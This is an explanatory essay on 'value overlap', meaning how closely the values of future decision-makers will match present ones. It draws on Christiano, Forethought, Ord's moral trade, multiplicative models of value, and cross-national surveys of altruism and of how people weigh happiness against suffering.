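# How Closely Future Decision-Makers Will Share Present Values, and How to Measure It

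## Two reasons to expect a good future

Writers who expect the long-run future (the centuries and millennia after everyone now alive has died) to go well often assume that whoever makes the decisions then will want roughly what people want now. In *Why might the future be good?*, a post on his blog Rational Altruist, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2013) described two versions of this hope. In the first, which we can call the self-interest picture, the people in charge want the best for themselves. Their lives have moral value, they bargain with each other, and the world they produce is good to live in. In the second, the altruism picture, some future people hold altruistic values broadly like Christiano's own and use their influence to create a rich and valuable world.

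In his post, Christiano describes both worlds as good "by my lights as well as theirs", which assumes that their values agree with his. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that someone who expects a good future has more reason to work on human survival, while someone who does not has more reason to work against suffering on an astronomical scale. He breaks Christiano's argument into three premises: people who care most about the future will have outsized influence over it, their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's by Christiano's own standard, and people with that influence and those values will make the future good. Crawford disputes all three, but he ends up deeply uncertain rather than expecting a bad future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, though sympathetic to the optimistic view, list the extent of agreement among the key unanswered questions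 in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

### What each picture needs

Suppose a woman alive today wants people in the future to live happily and nobody to mistreat animals. On the self-interest picture, the people of a town two hundred years from now bargain over housing, wages and noise, each looking after their own household, and nearly everyone ends up content. Her wish for people comes true if the lives they want are ones she would call good. If they settle for a comfortable stupor, but she thinks a good life includes effort and friendship, she would be disappointed. Animals take no part in the bargaining, so their treatment depends on whether cruelty benefits the townspeople.

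Suppose a woman today cares about animals for their own sake, and one household in twenty in the future does too, and spends and votes accordingly. She might find the way these households eat, dress and worship baffling, but that doesn't matter to her as long as they share her moral aims and have enough influence to act on them. Christiano suspected that altruists with 1% of the resources would still account for most of the value, as he measures it. But altruists who used the same money and votes to save souls would do nothing for the animals she cares about.

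So the self-interest picture needs broad agreement about what makes a life go well, and a reason to think that what is good for the bargainers is good overall. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, doubts that such a reason exists on most moral views. People who want to improve their own lives may even create bad lives for others if they benefit from it. The altruism picture needs only a minority to agree, but they have to agree about morality, which is harder to achieve.

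Some arguments draw on both motives. The online essay *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* starts from the claim that humans are "generally not evil, just lazy". It argues that people tolerate suffering when this saves them effort, but that the most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering. It adds that people will go to a little trouble to reduce suffering, and that technology will make this take less and less effort. The argument only requires future people to dislike suffering mildly, but a future with less suffering could still lack most of what the woman in the example hoped for.

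### What each picture recommends now

On the self-interest picture, the priority now is to maintain the conditions for good bargaining. Christiano's list includes a smoothly functioning society, people who know what really makes them happy and pursue it, effective governments, efficient markets, and sound management of externalities (the costs and benefits of a transaction for outsiders). On the altruism picture, the important questions are what future people will value, how much influence goes to those who share one's values, and whether altruists have the means to carry out their projects. Christiano thought that many of his practical disagreements with other people arose from differences in which picture they took more seriously. He rarely saw anyone discuss this, and when they did, the discussion tended to become a contest of political ideologies.

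However, the advice does not follow so directly from the pictures, as his own position shows. He gave most weight to altruism as a source of value, but he concluded that his main concern should be a future without disruptions, because he expected altruistic values to gain influence anyway through long-run selection for patient people. If he had thought altruism unlikely to win out, he wrote, he would have wanted to change that. He still saw some use in spreading altruism faster, mostly because it might make disruptions less likely. What to do now therefore depends on how much each motive contributes and how well each will fare without help.

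In June of the same year, Christiano (2013) went further in *Against moral advocacy*. He thought it far-fetched to try to change long-term social values, for example by getting people to care more about animals or God, but his main objection was that such a change would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with reducing suffering, starts from nearly the opposite presumption, that spreading beneficial values is promising because the influence may last into whatever society succeeds this one. An estimate of how closely future values will match present ones would bear directly on this dispute, because someone who expects a close match has little to gain from advocacy.

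### The terms of the question

A value here is something a person wants or judges good in its own right, while a factual belief concerns how things are or what an action would cause. To use Forethought's example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. If they still disagreed after accepting the same forecast, the remaining disagreement would be about values. Similarly, future people who know more may behave quite unlike anyone today and still share today's values.

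Self-interest and altruism differ in whom they concern. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish self-regarding preferences, which are about things that directly affect the person who has them, from other-regarding preferences, which remain even when nothing affects that person. Wanting to help an injured stranger is an other-regarding preference, and so is wanting the stranger to suffer. Altruism includes only the benevolent other-regarding preferences.

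Preferences also differ in how far ahead they look. A pensioner may want a lower heating bill this winter and also want the language of her village to outlive her. The wish about the language is one of her *long-run preferences*, which are what she wants for the far future apart from what she wants for herself soon. Christiano thinks most of what people now want concerns themselves and the near term, so long-run preferences may be a small and unfamiliar part of anyone's mind. A group's *aggregate preferences* are what its members would jointly bring about, which depends on each member's wishes and power and on how they settle disagreements. For example, a family that votes on its holiday may choose a different one from a family with the same wishes in which whoever pays decides.

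A stated preference is what someone says they want. A *reflective preference* is what they would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through in a way they endorse. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes the same idea as what someone would value if "perfectly wise and informed". Forethought gives an example in which you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. Many people would buy the present anyway. People would also disagree about what proper reflection involves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that some would want to become much smarter and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would largely keep their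 present moral intuitions and only learn more facts.

*Moral convergence* would occur if reflection led people with different starting values to the same moral view. People can act together without converging. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines a utilitarian and a Hindu who promote vegetarianism together for very different reasons and may disagree on other issues.

*Value drift* is change over time in what people or institutions value. Christiano's example is a foundation meant to last for generations. It can extend its influence only by hiring, and the new staff have a strong say in what it does, so its working values move back towards those of the people available to hire. To prevent this, a founder might write a deed that forbids later trustees to change the foundation's purpose. That would be a small-scale version of *value lock-in*, a state in which one set of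 values controls the future and can no longer be displaced. The deed falls short of full lock-in because a court can usually find a way around it. Reducing the risk of drift can increase the risk of lock-in, because a safeguard against drift also preserves the founder's mistakes.

The founder may well be mistaken, and may suspect it. *Moral uncertainty* is not knowing which moral view is correct, or which one you would endorse on reflection. In the book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss questions such as how to weigh animals' interests against humans' and how strong our duties to distant strangers are. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, from an introductory website, considers a diner choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish. If she has slightly more confidence in common-sense morality, which permits the meat, she could follow it, but she would risk doing something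 wrong that she could have avoided by choosing the vegetarian dish. Someone in her position also has no single standard for judging the future, because the town two hundred years from now might do well by one of the views she half believes and badly by another.

### Two kinds of bargaining

Christiano's post discusses two kinds of bargaining. In the self-interest picture, the parties want good lives for themselves. Later, he imagines successful bargaining over humanity's long-term interests, where the parties negotiate about what the world should be like, including parts they will never see. He guesses that the outcome would be worse than one guided by his own values, by perhaps a factor of ten.

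Bargains among self-interested people work because people have different tastes, needs or resources. Two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch can both gain by swapping, as Ord notes, and they can do so without any opinion about right and wrong.

Ord's main example is of a different kind. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul donates 10% of his income to the global poor and does not think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and either may end the deal at any time. Paul gives up a minor convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at modest cost. Neither has changed the other's mind,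 but each judges the world better by their own moral view, which makes the deal a *moral trade*. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post on a similar swap, observes that it would be a bad trade for purely selfish reasons, since one person loses money and the other loses meat, and this is a convenient way to distinguish the two kinds of bargain.

The boundary between them is messy. Ord's formal definition requires that differences in the parties' moral views make the trade possible. It excludes two charities that exchange a car for a website redesign, even if both think the world gains, because different resource needs explain the swap. It includes a case where Victoria pays someone to stop eating meat, which Ord calls mixed moral trade because the other side gains only personally. Kaufman (2015), in *Ethics trading*, describes a real arrangement that also looks mixed, in which he sometimes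 passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten and, in exchange, a vegan friend has some of the cheese they miss. Ord also counts a deal between two people who each believe that morality gives a special place to one's own family, although to an observer it would look very much like self-interest.

(The word has a further use, in work on moral uncertainty, where the bargaining takes place inside one person. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider a donor who splits her giving among charities in proportion to her confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. No second person is involved.)

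Confusing self-interested bargaining with moral trade leads to misplaced confidence. The first could succeed completely in the town two hundred years from now and leave its farm animals no better off. Moral trade could help them, because someone in the negotiation would be willing to give something up for them. It also requires less agreement than the altruism picture does, since Victoria does not have to convert Paul or outvote him. But it works only if someone like Victoria exists and has something Paul wants.

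How much she can achieve with her resources depends on how much other people value having more. Some preferences, such as hunger, are *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies them and people lose little by giving away the rest. Others are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. A donor who wants as many children vaccinated as possible has linear preferences if there are always more children to vaccinate. Forethought thinks mutual gains are especially unlikely where most preferences are linear and for different things, because each side then has a use for everything it holds.

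Testing the premise behind Christiano's two pictures first requires a definition of *value overlap*, which is how good a future shaped by other people's values is by one's own values, as a share of how good it would be if one's own had shaped it. The other people are the *future decision-makers*, whoever will control the use of resources in the long run, each weighted by the power they hold. The next step is to measure what people now want for the far future, and then how values change, whose values gain influence, how reflection affects values, what altruism and self-interest each produce, and what bargaining between moral views adds or destroys. Those estimates then have to be combined into one figure, or a range, that allows for moral uncertainty. It only makes sense to choose between improving institutions and trying to influence what people value after this has been done.

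## Defining what is to be measured

Take the woman who wants people to live happily and nobody to mistreat animals, and call her Ana. Compare two futures. In one, whoever ends up in control shapes the world as they see fit. In the other, Ana's values shape it, and the people in charge have the same resources, technology and competence. Ana's value overlap compares the two by her own standard:

*value overlap = (value to Ana of the future others would make) ÷ (value to Ana of the future her own values would make)*

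If the overlap is 1, she loses nothing by leaving the future to other people, and if it is 0.1, she loses nine tenths of what she could have had. The condition of equal competence limits the figure to differences in values, because a society that shared all her aims could still disappoint her by governing itself badly.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano guessed that a bargained future would be worse than his own by perhaps a factor of ten, which puts his overlap at about 0.1. He thought a factor of 1,000 unlikely, so the overlap is probably above 0.001. He did not calculate his guess, and he warned that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. The guess is still a good model because he specified the standard (his own values), whose wishes count (humanity's, without their near-term interests) and when the comparison applies (after successful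 bargaining).

Other people could put the ratio far lower. Forethought uses it to illustrate a world where hardly anyone's values converge. In that world, a person holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she held all of it. Her ratio is seven orders of magnitude below Christiano's.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which MacAskill places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He estimates Flourishing at 5–10%. This is close to Christiano's number but measures something different, because Flourishing also falls when people with good values fail to coordinate or when an early mistake becomes permanent.

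### Choices behind the ratio

The simplest standard is one person's values. A donor choosing between causes acts on her own values, and she can at least try to say how much better one future is than another. A government might prefer to use its society's values, but then someone has to combine the members' wishes, and the result can hide what individuals lose. For example, half of a country's people might want its land left wild and half might want to farm it, with each half seeing no value in the other's use. If their descendants still divide the land evenly between the two uses, the country's overlap with them is 1, but each half's overlap is 0.5.

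Ana also has to decide which of her values belong in the standard. Christiano emphasises the parts of his values that depend least on accident. He prefers values that come from his biology to those that come from his childhood, and either to those that depend on his current blood sugar. He says this makes him more optimistic, but part of the gain comes from the definition, because limiting the standard to what most humans share raises the overlap without any change in what future people do. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values with people who think it must be radically different. The two groups could give the same future opposite scores.

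Stated values are easier to measure than reflective ones, and people act on them. But they contain factual mistakes, and someone who later corrected a mistake would not want the old answer to count. Reflective values avoid this problem, but the measurer has to choose among many ways to idealise a person. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists several, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, freedom from bias, greater intelligence or empathy, and the end point of a long process of argument. According to MacAskill, someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts can also substitute reflective preferences for the "correct" moral view. Reflective values seem the better standard for decisions about the far future, provided that the measurer idealises present and future people in the same way. If future people have reflected for centuries and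 Ana has not, a low overlap may only show that they have got further in their reflection than she has.

The ratio concerns the future that people will make, so it has to weight them by power. If 900 out of 1,000 future people share Ana's values but together own a tenth of the resources, a headcount would show 90% support for her values, but her allies could shape only a tenth of the world. In the extreme case of a global dictatorship, only the dictator's values matter. A headcount would suit a question about democratic legitimacy, or about how many future people Ana would get on with.

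Bargaining can change Ana's overlap a great deal. Suppose people who share her values control 1% of resources, the other 99% is worth 0.05 to her per unit, and value adds up across resources. Before any deals, her overlap is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06. If her allies persuade the others to make concessions that matter little to them but raise 0.05 to 0.2, it becomes about 0.21. The figure after bargaining describes the world people would live in, and Forethought also treats value after trade as what ultimately matters. The figure before bargaining is still useful because comparing the two shows how much of the result depends on deals that might fail or involve threats.

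Finally, measuring overlap as a ratio requires choosing a zero point. Suppose Ana gives extinction 0 points, the present world continued indefinitely 20, the future others would make 40, and the future her own values would make 100. Her overlap is 0.4 if zero is extinction, but 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, if zero is the present world. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, set zero at extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it. That choice lets people compare a low overlap directly with a risk of extinction, which they need to do when choosing between the two problems.

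They define amounts of value by choices between gambles. A future is worth 0.3 to you if you are indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 30% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The same test works for overlap if we replace the best feasible future with the one your own values would make. An overlap of 0.1 then means you are indifferent between humanity's bargained future and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future run on your own values. Christiano did not express his guess as a gamble. Anyone who would refuse this one should put their own overlap higher than 0.1.

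The method works only if Ana can compare any two prospects, which MacAskill acknowledges is a very substantive assumption. It also fails if she thinks that even a future run on her own values would be no better than extinction. A small fraction can still describe a very good world. Moorhouse points out in the discussion thread that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might be wildly better than the present, with real joy and freedom.

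### Why similar opinions are not overlap

People who agree about nearly everything today could still create futures that they would each consider almost worthless to the other's values. Forethought argues that much present agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks a good life consists only of pleasant experience will support a new hospital, and so will someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want. But if technology could produce either kind of life in pure form, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with few wishes left to satisfy, which the second might find empty. If both ranked the improvements they wanted, their lists might both start with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty and then diverge, and most of the long-run future could come after that point.

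Opinions can also match because people face consequences for disagreeing. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outward conformity may have turned into real agreement, but a survey in 1891 could not have distinguished between them. On many questions that may matter most, such as how to treat digital minds, a survey would record little because many people have no view yet.

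People's values can also be closer than they sound. A nationalist who wants his compatriots to flourish sounds very unlike Ana, who cares about everyone. But Christiano observes that wanting people with some morally irrelevant property to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish. If the nationalist filled his share of the future with happy compatriots, Ana might get most of what she wants for people, although perhaps nothing for animals.

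### Adding and multiplying

Suppose the value of the future depends on ten moral questions, drawn from the ways of going wrong that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss: how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, what we owe digital minds, who gets the resources of space, how to weigh happiness against suffering, which activities to ban, how much lives should vary, how much inequality to allow, whether to discount the future, and how long to reflect before settling anything. Suppose also that future decision-makers agree with Ana 90% on each question, meaning that their answer secures 90% of what she thinks is at stake in it.

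On an additive model with equal weights, her overlap is the average of her ten agreement scores, 0.9. On a multiplicative model, it is their product, about 0.35. If her agreement on one question, perhaps digital minds, falls to 0.01, the average drops only to about 0.81, but the product drops to about 0.004.

| Agreement with Ana | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten questions | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
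| 0.9 on nine, 0.01 on one | about 0.81 | about 0.004 |
| 0.8 on all ten | 0.8 | about 0.1 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0.5 | about 0.001 |

The products in the last two rows match Christiano's factors of 10 and 1,000. If value multiplies, 80% agreement on each question gives the factor of 10 and 50% agreement gives the factor of 1,000, so a moderate error in measuring agreement causes a hundredfold error in the overlap.

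In survey results, "90% agreement" usually means that nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, which doesn't measure how many agree on a whole set of questions. Suppose nine in ten people give Ana's answer to each of ten questions. The share who give all ten of her answers can range from zero, if a different tenth of the population dissents on each question, to 90%, if the same tenth dissents every time. It is about 35% if the answers are independent.

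Moorhouse and MacAskill think value behaves more like a product of several factors, because a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, would see almost no value in a vast civilisation populated by the wrong kind of beings. Someone who values happiness, freedom and diversity might see little value in a world of happy, free clones. They add that a person who has severe depression but everything else they could want may have wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives. Some historical evidence supports this too, since many past societies accepted slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong with it.

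To show the effect, they imagine a future whose value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product halves with each added factor and is about 0.03 with five. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th has a value of about 0.48. In MacAskill's six-factor example, five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and the other is 0.03, so their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021.

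These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. People who reason well about one moral question may also reason well about the next, and if all five factors always took the same value, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high. The number of factors also depends partly on how we divide up the questions. Ten questions at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, while twenty give 0.12. The toy model shows how overlap could be low despite wide agreement, but it does not give a reliable estimate of that overlap.

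A single view can also add at one level and multiply at another. A total utilitarian multiplies the number of lives by their quality within each galaxy, then adds up the galaxies. If half the galaxies go to people who agree with Ana completely, and half to people whose use of them is worth nothing to her, her overlap is 0.5. If instead everyone agreed with her 50% on each of the ten questions, average agreement would be the same, but her overlap would be about 0.001. This is a reason to look for people who share all of someone's values, even if they are few, as well as for broad partial agreement.

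### Views that escape the product

Some people mind mistakes much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best on that view, and *easygoing* if a wide range is. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, on an Earth restored to natural health. Someone who only wants people to live the lives they choose might rate this future as close to the best possible, and would have a high overlap with many people who disagree with her about other things.

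A view on which value rises in proportion to resources, without limit, is fussy. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A society would also have to put its resources to the best uses, because these are probably far better than ordinary good ones. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on such a view and 0.8 on views with an upper limit.

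An upper limit on value does not guarantee that a view is easygoing, however. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can probably affect only a tiny part of the total, and over that small range value still rises almost in proportion to resources. If it applies to humanity's own contribution, with good and bad things counted separately, a very small share of bad things can cancel most of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of view that is plausibly easygoing. It sets a low limit on the value humanity can add and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit. They doubt this view, partly because it implies that a slight change in the balance across millions of galaxies could turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best. But many people's intuitions about common-sense utopia are easygoing, and for anyone who keeps those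 intuitions, the product model exaggerates the loss from disagreement.

### Futures worse than nothing

The product model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never give a future a negative score. If future people spread factory farming across thousands of planets, Ana would prefer an empty universe, but the model would still give that future a small positive score. When a reader raised negative futures in the discussion thread, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures were very unlikely or should be ignored.

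The objection shows that the product model fails as a general account of value, but it does not undermine the overlap ratio. Values defined by gambles can be negative, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −1 on some views and −10,000 on another. Letting every factor be negative would not fix the model, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. A better model would let one factor be positive or negative, depending on whether the lives in that future are good or bad on balance, and let population size magnify it.

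Even a modest chance of a bad future can change the estimate. If Ana sees a 90% chance of an overlap of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a future as bad as her own would be good, her expected overlap is 0.09 − 0.1, slightly below zero. The result also depends on how heavily she weighs bad things. MacAskill's tentative personal estimate is that they deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things. If both take the same resources to produce, a future would then have no net value once between a fifth (at four times the weight) and an eleventh (at ten times) of its resources went to bad things.

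### A strict standard of convergence

Value overlap is a matter of degree, but Forethought also defines a demanding condition, *widespread, accurate and motivational convergence*, which it assumes would be enough for a future with at least half the value of the best feasible one. The condition is met if most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and this understanding significantly motivates them to bring it about. Forethought doubts that this would happen even under reasonably good conditions, without obstacles such as early value lock-in. "Accurate" can mean either true or matching what the person measuring would value on reflection.

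A future could meet any two parts of the standard and fail the third. If one household in twenty cares about animals and acts on it, Ana's allies are accurate and motivated but not widespread. If nearly everyone believes that animals matter but keeps eating them, they lack motivation. If nearly everyone works hard to save souls, their convergence is inaccurate by Ana's standard.

The required motive is a wish to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*, as opposed to *de re*, which is wanting a particular thing that one believes to be good. Suppose two of Ana's allies work to protect wild animals, then learn that most of those animals live in misery. The one who only ever wanted to protect wildlife carries on, while the one who wanted to do what was best changes her plans.

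MacAskill notes that wanting the good *de dicto* has a poor reputation in academic philosophy, because critics think it fetishistic to care about goodness as such rather than about particular people and things. He replies that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, people who were not looking for that range would reach it only by coincidence. This reply is weaker on an easygoing view, where Ana would do well enough if people cared about the right particular things and never asked what was best.

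## Measuring what people now want for the long run

The natural starting point for estimating value overlap is what people alive today want for the far future. If Ana's neighbours already want something very different from what she wants, she needs a reason to expect their descendants to agree with her. Ordinary opinion polls are little help to her because they cover issues like taxes or immigration, and people's answers mix what they value with what they expect to happen and what they stand to gain.

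### Taking the snapshot

The questions should be about distant outcomes rather than current policy. A voter who opposes a carbon tax may care as much about people in the year 3000 as one who supports it, but doubt that the tax will work. The link between values and policy views also varies from place to place. For *Universalism* (2025), Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries about how they would divide money between someone close to them and a stranger. In rich Western countries, people who gave strangers more also tended to favour redistribution, immigration and help for the global poor. In low- and middle-income countries, the same choices explained very little of people's political views, so researchers there could infer little about values from policy opinions.

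The survey must also exclude near-term self-interest. If Ana asks her neighbours whether the future should be rich, some will think of their own pensions. To avoid this, she can ask about a date so far ahead that nobody they know will be alive, or have them choose on other people's behalf. Cappelen and colleagues used the second method, asking respondents to imagine that they had earned $1,000 but had to give all of it to two other people. This rule keeps greed out of the answer, but it also hides how generous respondents are, because those who care equally about both recipients would split the money equally whether they care a lot or a little.

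Separating ends from means takes follow-up questions. A man who wants future people to be wealthy may want it for the pleasure wealth buys, for the freedom it gives, or because he admires great monuments. An interviewer can ask whether he would still want the wealth if it brought no pleasure. Researchers also need to ask separately what people believe is possible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a seven-point scale running from "Working to reduce present day injustices" to "Working to make the long term future better". In a small first survey, how much people favoured the present and how much they doubted that anyone can influence the long-term future both helped to predict where they placed themselves. Someone who chooses present injustices because they doubt the long-term future can be influenced may want the same future as someone who chooses the long term.

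Ana should also let people answer that they have no view, and count those answers separately. Suppose 40% of people agree with her about digital minds, 20% disagree and 40% have no view. Agreement could end up anywhere between 40% and 80%, depending on what the undecided come to think. If she forced everyone to choose and the undecided split evenly, she would report 60% agreement without knowing how much that figure could change. This problem is likely to be common, because many people have no view yet on such questions.

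### Why Christiano expected agreement

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano said that what humanity wants for the long run is an empirical question he was not well equipped to answer, and he offered observations instead of data. One was that people seem to reason differently about the far future. Even when nobody will hold them to account, they make judgments that others would praise, which tend to favour other people's interests. He conceded that one might call this a bias, but he thought that all human preferences seem to come from processes like this one, including the altruistic values he was using to judge futures.

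That reply works if the same process will guide people when they have real resources to spend. A neighbour who tells Ana that every future person matters equally, and then leaves his whole estate to his nephew, has given her two pieces of evidence. A survey alone cannot settle whether the bequest is a better guide than his words to what he would do with a share of a galaxy, or only shows that he is fond of his nephew.

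Christiano also observed that most people endorse what they would want if they were better informed, and disapprove of attempts to lock in hastily considered values. He added that they are often overconfident about what their better-informed selves would want. People who agree on this procedure may therefore expect different results from it. Two people who both want humanity to think for another thousand years before deciding anything may hold conflicting views and each expect the thinking to support their own.

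His remaining reason was that he thought loyalty to family, nation or species distorts general concern only modestly, because people are sensitive to fairness and rarely wish to spend a large part of civilisation's resources on themselves. He also thought that people's concern widens fairly reliably once they have met their basic needs and considered more arguments. He still expected significant disagreement on many moral judgments, but he would have been surprised if moral preferences were widely scattered. This was partly because he sympathised with so many people's accounts of what they wanted, even when those accounts differed from his own.

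Christiano admitted that he had listened mostly to academics and intellectuals, who might differ from other people even in the forward-looking part of their values. A set of online polls also drew on an unusual group, people who answer questions about what they want to pass on to the future. *Who Cares About The Future?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports 2,932 responses to polls about what people most try to promote with their actions. Deep values came second out of 32 options, intellectual opinions third and moral norms fifth, all ahead of family (eighth), nation (tenth) and DNA (eleventh). These respondents ranked their ideals above their relatives, which seems to support Christiano, although "deep values" could refer to vegetarianism or to saving souls.

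### Agreement on means

Even if every survey found wide agreement, that would not resolve Forethought's worry that people may agree on health, wealth and autonomy only as means to other ends, and may disagree once they have plenty of all three.

A survey could completely miss a disagreement about what makes a life good. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours values only pleasant experience and another values only satisfied preferences. They will give the same answers when she asks about things like health and poverty. But suppose she asks about a woman with a rare gift for mathematics who could either spend fifty mostly frustrating years on a proof and succeed at the end, or take a treatment that removes her ambition and leaves her blissful. The first neighbour would recommend the treatment, while the second would think it destroys most of what made her life worth living. They had never noticed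 this disagreement because no such treatment exists, and doctors can do a great deal of good without settling it.

A useful survey question about ends therefore has to describe a world where everyone already has health, wealth and freedom, and then make people choose between things that today rarely conflict. Such questions are strange, and people may answer them badly. The best large surveys avoid this problem by asking about familiar choices, so they give good information about only some values.

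### How far concern extends

The one by Cappelen and colleagues is the most useful of them for Christiano's claim about group loyalties. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Gallup World Poll interviewers questioned nationally representative samples, mostly by telephone, in countries that hold about 85% of the world's population. Each respondent divided the hypothetical $1,000 three times. Two of the divisions were between a stranger from the respondent's own country and someone closer, drawn at random from five options: a relative, a friend, a neighbour, a person of the same religion and a person of the same ethnic background. The third was between a stranger from the respondent's country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Respondents were always to assume that both recipients had the same standard of living.

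On average, people gave about 63% of the money to the closer person. About 27% split it equally, 6% always gave everything to the closer person, and 60% gave the closer person more but not everything. People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries.

The researchers' model converts these splits into moral weights. If money has logarithmic value, so that each extra dollar matters less the more a person receives, then the share given to the closer person equals that person's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. A split of 63 to 37 implies that the closer person counts about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. An impartial observer who valued money the same way would consider this split about as good as dividing 97% of the money equally. By that standard, the average respondent's loyalty is equivalent to losing only 3% of the money, which fits Christiano's description of a modest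 distortion very well.

However, this result covers only two living humans who are equally well off. Respondents may give nothing to a being they leave out of consideration, and under the logarithmic model the loss from giving someone nothing has no upper limit. A minority of respondents in this survey gave the stranger nothing, but nearly everyone might do so if the stranger were a chicken.

The survey also counts against Christiano's idea that concern widens as people's needs are met. Richer respondents were slightly less even-handed than poorer ones in the same country, and richer countries were, if anything, slightly less even-handed than poorer ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth alone produced universal concern. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to about 46% in Ethiopia. The survey compared people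 at one point in time, so it does not show how people change as they become richer.

In rich Western countries, graduates were more even-handed than other people, but in low- and middle-income countries they tended to be less even-handed. Someone who talks mainly to Western academics could therefore easily assume that education and wide concern go together everywhere.

A respondent's country explains only 8.4% of the variation in these answers. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, found something similar among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Country explained 13.5% of the variation in patience and 12.3% of the variation in altruism. So most of the disagreement Ana faces is probably with people in her own country rather than between national cultures. However, some of the variation between individuals is noise, for example from respondents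 who mishear a question, and Cappelen and colleagues warn that they cannot say how much.

Falk and colleagues measured patience by having respondents make five choices between money today and more money in twelve months, with each offer depending on the previous answer, and rate their own willingness to wait. The choices cover only a year, and someone can wait that long for a bigger payment out of pure self-interest. To measure altruism, they asked respondents how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received €1,000, and how willing they were to give to good causes. This measure records how much people would give but not to what, the opposite of the $1,000 division. A donor who wants to end factory farming and a donor who wants to save souls can get the same score. Across countries, average patience and average altruism are practically uncorrelated (−0.01), so a researcher cannot use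 one as a proxy for the other.

A researcher also can't trust a survey question just because it sounds right. Falk and colleagues compared their measures of patience and altruism with similar questions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. For patience, the question was whether children should learn thrift. For altruism, it was how much respondents resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Across countries, the correlations were 0.09 for patience and 0.20 for altruism, and neither differed significantly from zero.

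### Happiness, suffering and the number of people

Questions about who should exist, and how happy they must be, are closer to the choices that will shape the far future. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied these questions in nine experiments with a total of 5,776 Americans recruited online.

In one experiment, 474 people said what percentage of happiness would make it better for a world to exist than not. In that world, either some people were extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with a feeling like being tortured, or everyone experienced both feelings in the same proportion. The average answer was about 75%, which means that participants gave suffering about three times as much weight as happiness. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in another version the researchers made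 both feelings mild, told 278 participants that the two were exactly equal in strength, and excluded anyone who did not accept this. When the question concerned the share of happy people, the average fell to about 62%, which means that suffering got about 1.6 times as much weight as happiness. The most common answer was 51%, as expected from someone who weighs the two equally.

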